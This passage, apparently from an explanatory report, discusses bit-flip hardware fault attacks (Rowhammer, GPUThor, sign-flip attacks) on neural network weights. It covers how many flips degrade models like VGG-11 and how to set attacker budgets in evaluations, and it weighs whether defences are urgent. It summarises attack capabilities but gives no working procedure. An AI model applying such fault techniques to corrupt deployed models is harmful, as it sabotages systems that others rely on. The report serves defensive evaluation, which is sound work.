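| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
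| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

About 20 bit flips cut one VGG-11's accuracy to 25%, and it took 94 more to cut it to 11%. Few attackers would bother with the extra 94, since the model is already useless at 25%. An evaluation that counts them makes the model look much harder to attack than it is.

The average number of flips needed to reach 11% also differs 2.7-fold between undefended copies of VGG-11. If researchers tested a defence on a single copy and the number of flips rose 2.7-fold, they couldn't tell whether the defence or a lucky starting point had caused the increase.

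Hector and colleagues found an extreme example in earlier work, which reported that attacks on one VGG-11 needed an average of 56.6 bit flips in one experiment and 16.4 in another. The attack needed only ten on a version released for checking the results. Almost all of that version's weights were close to zero, but each layer had one with a magnitude of about 3. That weight set the step size for the whole layer, so flipping the top bit of a tiny weight could change it by about 3.

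They recommend fixing the attacker's budget or at least reporting several levels of damage. With a budget of ten flips, for example, the average attack would take every VGG-11 copy below 50% but none to 25%. A defender could then compare that budget with what the hardware allows.

For Rowhammer, the budget should also state how many flips share a page, how long the attacker can hammer and how many crashes they can risk. For example, ObfusBFA's tests include TBT attacks with 97 to 147 flips, although Tol and colleagues had found that real memory couldn't supply even the 44 flips of a smaller TBT attack. Stopping TBT is therefore weak evidence that a defence is needed, or that it would stop the attacks that real memory permits.

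### Has anyone done this outside research?

DeepHammer, GPUThor, LATCH and the other fault attacks on models were research demonstrations on hardware that the researchers owned or rented. It is not publicly known whether a criminal or a government has ever changed a deployed model through a hardware fault.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Reloading the model usually removes the fault, and an operator may blame a sudden loss of accuracy on a bad memory chip. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's list of 38 attack methods has no separate entry for Rowhammer or fault injection, but its study covered theft, so we can infer little about sabotage from the omission.

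Attackers have used some related methods in practice, such as exploiting the flaw in servers' management controllers. People have also sold add-on chips that use fault injection to make a Nintendo Switch run unapproved software. These cases show that attackers will use firmware and hardware faults when doing so gets them something useful, but they don't show that anyone has used such faults against a neural network.

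### Minor concern or reason to act now?

Some researchers and developers think bit flips are a minor concern because attackers can break in by ordinary means. Sadi and colleagues argued in 2021 that bit-flip attacks require too much knowledge of the model to be easy in practice, whereas attackers can gain privileged access through phishing, browser flaws or infected flash drives. The maintainers of vLLM took a similar view when they declined a patch against bit flips. Defenders who spend money and staff time on exotic faults also have less of both for patching, passwords and backups.

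RAND indirectly supports this view. It found that many ways of stealing weights are widely accessible, and gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device. An organisation that hasn't dealt with such threats has little reason to start with Rowhammer.

Those who want action now point to how quickly the attacks have become easier. Early attacks needed the weights, some data and a long search. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that needs the weights but no data or repeated search, and flips the signs of a few weights. On a full-precision AlexNet, 17 simulated flips reduced accuracy by 98.2%, almost as much as the 99.6% reduction from 17 flips in the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack. CoarseHammer doesn't need the weights, and GPUThor made flips in graphics memory far more common within about a year of GPUHammer.

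Hardware is also slow to change. Thiergart and colleagues argue that laboratories must press for new security features while vendors are still designing chips, because these features take years to develop. An owner may keep a card for years after researchers find a better way to attack it.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. The sceptics are right about someone who can already get root access, and about the laboratory with a dedicated cluster. Their argument is much weaker for a shared GPU, where the attacker may have only an ordinary account and use a bit flip to do more than the account allows. Better passwords don't remove that risk if the attacker is a legitimate user.

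Although attacks are becoming easier, not every defence is justified. Turning on ECC and the IOMMU, hashing the loaded weights and keeping untrusted users off the GPU have low enough overhead to adopt now. All of these except ECC also help against ordinary intrusion. A company choosing its next GPUs can reasonably prefer those on which researchers have found no bit flips. The evidence for adding special monitoring circuits or accepting a less accurate machine-learning model is much weaker, because researchers have tested those defences mainly with simulated flips.
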